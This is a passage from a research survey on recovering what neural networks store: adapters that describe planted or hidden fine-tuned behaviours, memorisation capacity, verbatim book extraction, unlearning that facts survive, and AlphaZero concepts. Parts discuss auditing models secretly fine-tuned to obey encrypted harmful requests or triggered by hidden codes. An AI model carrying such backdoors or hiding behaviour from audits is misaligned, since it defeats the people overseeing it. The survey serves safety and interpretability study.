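Shenoy and colleagues conclude that their method elicits an ability the model already has, because very little extra training is needed to bring it out. In a 14-billion-weight model, a rank-one adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Adding one fixed vector to the activations more than doubled the rate of correct reports, and a fixed vector could hardly contain a procedure for decoding hundreds of different updates. They also trained a model to attach a safety warning to every sentence, then asked it about its behaviour.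 Even without the adapter, words related to hazards and protective gear appeared in the model's middle layers, but they faded before the output. The adapter strengthened them enough to reach the answer.

*Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything* (2026) describes a small outside test of the released adapter. The experimenters replaced the adapter with a vector that makes the model play a spy, and detected planted behaviours about as often as with the adapter. One model had learned to structure every explanation as a circular journey. While playing a spy, it described its conversations as winding paths that come "full circle". The experimenters counted this as a correct report of the behaviour, but it could just as well be an example of it.

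The topics hardly ever came up without the code, so an ordinary leak can't explain the hidden-topic result. But the adapter might act as a general substitute for the code. Goel and colleagues suggest that a model may only need to trigger some version of the hidden behaviour to name it. That would also explain why the adapter could find topics but not codes, since the behaviour produces the topic, while the code appears only in the input. If so, the method draws out what the update holds by triggering the behaviour, without decoding the weights.

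Chen and colleagues swapped the updates and showed that the Reader's answer depends on which update is present, but a leak would produce the same result. A better test might be whether a model's reports depend on the same weights as the behaviour they describe. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) compares 32 pairs of adapters. In each pair, one adapter made a model report its preferences accurately and the other made it report them inaccurately. In the inaccurate models, the weights that mattered most for decisions were in layer 49, while those that mattered most for the reports were in layer 38.

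The weight oracle cannot leak in this way because its target network never runs. It is the clearest example of reading weights as data, but its answers are the least informative.

### Invented answers

A model trained to describe weights will sometimes make up an answer if none of its training examples had "none" as the correct answer. Goel and colleagues trained their topic adapter only on updates that had a topic.

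Shenoy and colleagues report a high rate of false positives despite their extra training stage. When a model has none of the behaviours in the training set, the adapter tends to report some of them anyway, especially with the original Llama model. They also tested the adapter on nine models that they had fine-tuned to obey encrypted harmful requests, as an attacker might do in secret. Only 7–28% of the adapter's answers, depending on the model, described the real behaviour. When a program condensed many answers into five guesses, the right one was among them 57.8% of the time. In one successful case, the first guess was that the model plays down medical emergencies, a false answer the adapter often gives.

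The adapter's reports are also easy to influence. Starting a model's answer for it had been one of the best ways to extract planted secrets. But in *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, the adapter gave far fewer correct reports after a misleading start. Even a neutral start led the original model to make false claims, with or without the adapter.

*Imprint Reader* tries to address this problem by including empty and random updates in training, which teach the Reader to give no description when there is nothing to describe. For a genuine update, however, the training always favours a specific description, so the Reader does not learn to report that an update has content it can't identify.

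### Why the tests may be too easy

Most of these test models had learned only one narrow thing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that simple tools can reveal the traces of such training. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of a model on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. When they converted this difference into words for a model that had learned false facts about baking, the top word was "Culinary". They also amplified the difference and added it to a fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote. A model that had learned to love cats then responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with "a cozy cat coffee".

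The team tested 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. An AI agent that received these traces worked out the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 10 times as many messages. For more specific details, the figures were 30% and 1%.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking-related text more likely in every context. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text made the agent fail, though in some models it also weakened what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. Success with narrow updates is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would work on ordinary ones. However, narrow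 training does not guarantee an easy test, since the Reader scored only 2% on single facts. Some models that Shenoy and colleagues used were also more realistic, with the planted behaviour in only 6–15% of the training examples.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied side effects of fine-tuning that may not have been planned. They collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published and used 1,523 prompts to measure whether each had become more or less willing to help with harmful requests. They then trained adapters to describe the changes. The adapters worked, to a degree, on new models and new categories of harm. They generally worked better when they received the fine-tuning update's contribution to each layer separately instead of mixed with the original model's. This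 is some evidence that an adapter can use the update itself, although its final answer of "safer" or "riskier" still depended mainly on the original weights in the late layers. The training descriptions came from the safety test results, so people still had to decide in advance what kind of change to look for.

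## How much of what a network stores has been recovered?

The share recovered varies widely depending on whether researchers measure what a network stores in bits, passages of text or facts. They recovered most of the largest amounts by prompting a model, reading its activations with a trained classifier, or training it further, rather than by structural perturbation.

### How many bits fit in a weight?

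A weight often takes up 16 bits in a computer's memory, but training can't use all of them to store information about the data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much it does store by treating memory as a form of compression. If someone who has the model can describe a dataset *x* in fewer bits than someone who doesn't, the difference is what the model holds about it:

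$$\text{mem}(x, \theta) = H(x) - H(x \mid \theta)$$

Here *H(x)* is the length of the shortest description of the data, and *H(x | θ)* is that length when the model's weights *θ* are available. The team estimated *H(x | θ)* from the probabilities the model assigns to the data.

A model can predict much of ordinary text from general patterns, which would confuse the measurement. Morris and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on random sequences of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits to specify, so a sequence takes 704. If a trained model gave every token in a sequence a probability of one half, describing the sequence using the model would take 64 bits, so the model would hold the other 640.

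As the team added sequences, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off. The maximum averaged 3.51 bits per weight for models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit numbers, so the extra precision added little storage. An earlier estimate, in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), was 2 bits per weight for facts such as the capital of the United States. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-data test on another family of small transformers and found only about 0.78 bits per weight.

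| Estimate | Bits per weight | Total for a model with 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes) |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 6.2 billion bits (0.8 gigabytes) |

These totals are extrapolations, because the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained on random data had about 20 million weights, 400 times fewer than the model in the table. They are also lower bounds, since a better training method might store more. Even so, a model the size of the one in the table may train on 15 trillion tokens, and 28.8 billion bits is only about one bit for every 500 tokens. Such a model can't have memorised more than a small part of its training text word for word.

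Capacity is only an upper limit on what a network stores, however. On real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then memorised less as they learned general patterns. The network that learned addition modulo 113 is an extreme case. At 3.6 bits per weight, its 227,000 weights could hold about 800,000 bits. That is about nine times the 87,000 bits needed for a table of all 12,769 sums, but the network learned a rule instead.

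Capacity gives only a rough idea of how little of a network's knowledge people have put into words. Bushnaq and colleagues used structural perturbation to split up matrices containing 28 million weights, which have room for about 100 million bits. Their labels for 9,972 pieces, at eight words each, contain about 1.2 million bits, even at a generous 15 bits per word. That is about 1% of the capacity, although the pieces recovered between 8% and 27% of the model's training compute. A good description of a general pattern can be very short, so 1% of the bits might be more than 1% of the knowledge.

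### Text recovered word for word

Recited text is easier to count because anyone can compare it with the original. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every 10 characters through the book.

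A passage counted as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. To reach even 0.1%, a model must give the right token a probability of about 87% on average, 50 times in a row. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96% of the first Harry Potter book and effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of passages chosen at random from Books3, the collection of nearly 200,000 books that both came from. The table shows how the share of a book counted as extracted changes with the model and the probability required.

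| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

All three models had been trained on both books. The amount extracted also depends on the length of the prompt. The team could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B when prompting with 50 tokens of the book, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens.

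A model may also complete a passage correctly because the passage is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured this by testing models on text written after their training ended, which the models can't have memorised. OLMo 2 32B correctly supplied the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and for about 1.8% of the newer passages, so about a quarter of the apparent memories could be guesses. With 50 tokens to supply, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

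A passage counted as memorised if Llama 3.1 70B gave it a higher probability than any original passage in a later book by the same author. Memorised passages covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of the thriller *Killer Instinct*. But only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would reliably appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% if a few tokens could differ. The other memorised passages had probabilities that were far higher than chance would explain but still tiny. To reliably produce a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone making a thousand attempts per second would need about seven times the age of the universe.

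More than half of that book is therefore detectable in the model but cannot be obtained by simply asking for it. The researchers could detect it only because they had the book and could check the probability of each passage. Exact matching also misses some text that a model can produce in slightly altered form. Allowing small differences raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57% in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026).

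*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on one author's books can make it reproduce other authors' books, with up to 85–90% of a book covered. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that this figure includes matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, which could leak some of the wording. The figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the models had memorised, though Cooper accepts that some of the longer matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine.

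Prompting can also recover data from later stages of training. Barbero and Gu (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted open models to produce examples like those used to train them to follow instructions and solve problems. Many matched the originals in meaning but not word for word. Training another model on these examples reproduced a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

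None of these results came from structural perturbation, which has been better at stopping recitation than at producing it. Merullo and colleagues, for example, stopped recitation by deleting flat directions from a model's weights.

### Facts that a model can recognise but not produce

A model may fail to give an answer that its activations mark as correct. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested for this with about 1,700 questions on who married whom, who wrote a book, which company made a product and which label released a record. They asked each of three models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, every question 1,000 times and collected the different answers. If the right answer never came up, they added it to the list.

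They then scored every answer and paired each right one with each wrong one. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of these pairs in which the right answer scored higher. Two of the four scoring methods used the probability that the model would produce the answer, and a third used the probability that it would call the answer true when asked. The fourth was a simple classifier that took only the model's activations as input. They trained it on other questions, so it could not have learned the answers itself.

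One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B produced "BMW" with a probability of 76% and "Volvo" with 1%. The list had two right answers and four wrong ones, so there were eight ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. Scoring answers by the model's probability of producing them ranked the right answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the classifier did so in all eight.

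On average across all the questions, the classifier scored 40% higher than the best other method. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Luck probably explains only a little of that 9%. All 1,000 answers were wrong for 56% of the questions, so the classifier picked out the correct answer in about one in six of those cases. A random ranking would do as well only if there were about five different wrong answers per question, which seems too few for 1,000 attempts at hard questions. The result is more convincing because the classifier's training examples of right answers were all the model's first choices, so any bias towards likely answers would have counted against an answer that never appeared.

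Using the classifier to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the missing right answers had been on the list. Recognising a fact is also much less than reading it out, because recognition requires someone to supply the question and the candidate answers. The Imprint Reader, which had neither, stated only 2% of new facts correctly. Gekhman and colleagues also changed nothing inside the models, so they could not test whether the models use the information the classifier detected.

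### Facts that return after removal

Another way to find hidden knowledge is to try to remove it and see whether it comes back. Developers sometimes try to erase some of what a model learned in training, a process called unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) asked whether unlearning removes facts or only makes them harder to reach.

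Under their strict standard for real removal, the weights after unlearning should not depend on what the right answer was. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but if it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead, the weights after unlearning should look the same. If they differ in a way that depends on the right answer, they still contain it.

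Nobody can check this directly, so Deeb and Roger used an indirect test. One of their datasets listed major events of the twentieth century with their years. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing when one event happened should not reveal the year of an unrelated one, so any improvement on the remaining fifth would have to come from information still in the weights. They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

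$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

The team tried three methods of unlearning. One pushed the model away from the right answers, one trained it on wrong answers, and one disrupted its activations on the unwanted subject. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. With the third method, the years came back even when the unlearning was strong enough to badly damage the model's other abilities.

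The results were different for facts the researchers had planted themselves. They fine-tuned the model on the birth years of invented people, then made it unlearn those years. With two of the three unlearning methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is probably little better than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, the many experiments that plant a fact and then look for it may be a poor guide to knowledge from a model's original training.

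A low recovery rate does not prove that a fact is gone, either. If each fact were hidden in a different way, retraining on some might not expose the others. To test a harder case, the team trained the first half of the model's layers on the birth years, then froze those layers and applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 35%, although the layers that held them had not changed, and retraining brought it back to 83%.

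*K-Bench* (2026), a comparison of 13 unlearning methods, raises a similar concern. It notes that claims of complete removal by methods that change the weights are based on question-and-answer tests. Methods that intervene only while the model is running may suppress an answer but leave the model's representation of it intact.

The same doubt applies to removal by structural perturbation. After Bayazit and colleagues fully retrained their damaged version of GPT-2 small, it did nearly as well as the original on related questions. Copies of the deleted facts may have survived elsewhere in the network, or the model may have learned enough from the new training to do without them. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, retraining exposed the hidden facts.

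### Have people learned anything new from a network?

In the studies described so far, the researchers had the book or the right answer to compare with. Recovering something that nobody knew is harder. The best-known attempt used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in its network that grandmasters could learn.

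AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The team compared the network's activations along the continuation it preferred, $z^+$, with those along a worse one, $z^-$. They then looked for a direction *v* that separated the two at every step *t*:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t$$

The team minimised the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *v*, which tends to make most of them zero. Such a direction might represent a concept, such as gaining space, that is more present in the better plan. For plans that work by avoiding something, the team reversed the inequality.

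To find the useful directions, the team trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each direction's concept and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions. They rejected 97.6% of the concepts this way. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games could describe them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games.

Four grandmasters then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

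| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But the fourth solved only one more puzzle, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group of grandmasters studied other positions, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The test with the earlier version of AlphaZero did include such a comparison, and that version improved much less when trained on random positions.

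The grandmasters' comments suggest that they learned something specific. In one position, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop just to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. The pawn move weakens the opposing king's defence and makes a queen sacrifice possible later. The grandmaster who was given this position had chosen the more natural bishop move, and called AlphaZero's "clever" after seeing the analysis. This player solved none of the four puzzles on that concept at first and two of the four new ones afterwards.

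The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without needing anyone to put them into words. The researchers described the concepts afterwards by relating them to familiar ones such as space and king safety. So they passed on some of what AlphaZero had learned without fully reading it out. They found the concepts by comparing activations, not by changing the network's weights.

Scientists have begun to try something similar with networks trained on biological and medical data. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) describes an algorithm for tracing how blood cells develop, which the researchers extracted from the internals of scGPT, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. They believe it is the first algorithm extracted this way that can compete with existing methods. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use a second network to break a medical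 model's internal representations into separate features. Their system then matches the features to standard clinical terms and tests whether they could help identify early signs of disease.

*From Observation to Insight* (2026) argues that studying a network reveals how the network works, but not necessarily how the world does. Chess largely avoids this difficulty, which arises in science, because a chess engine can test whether a plan is good by playing it out. One study the paper cites examined attention patterns in a model of gene activity and found that the circuits reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes control which. An accurate description of those circuits could therefore still be wrong about the biology.
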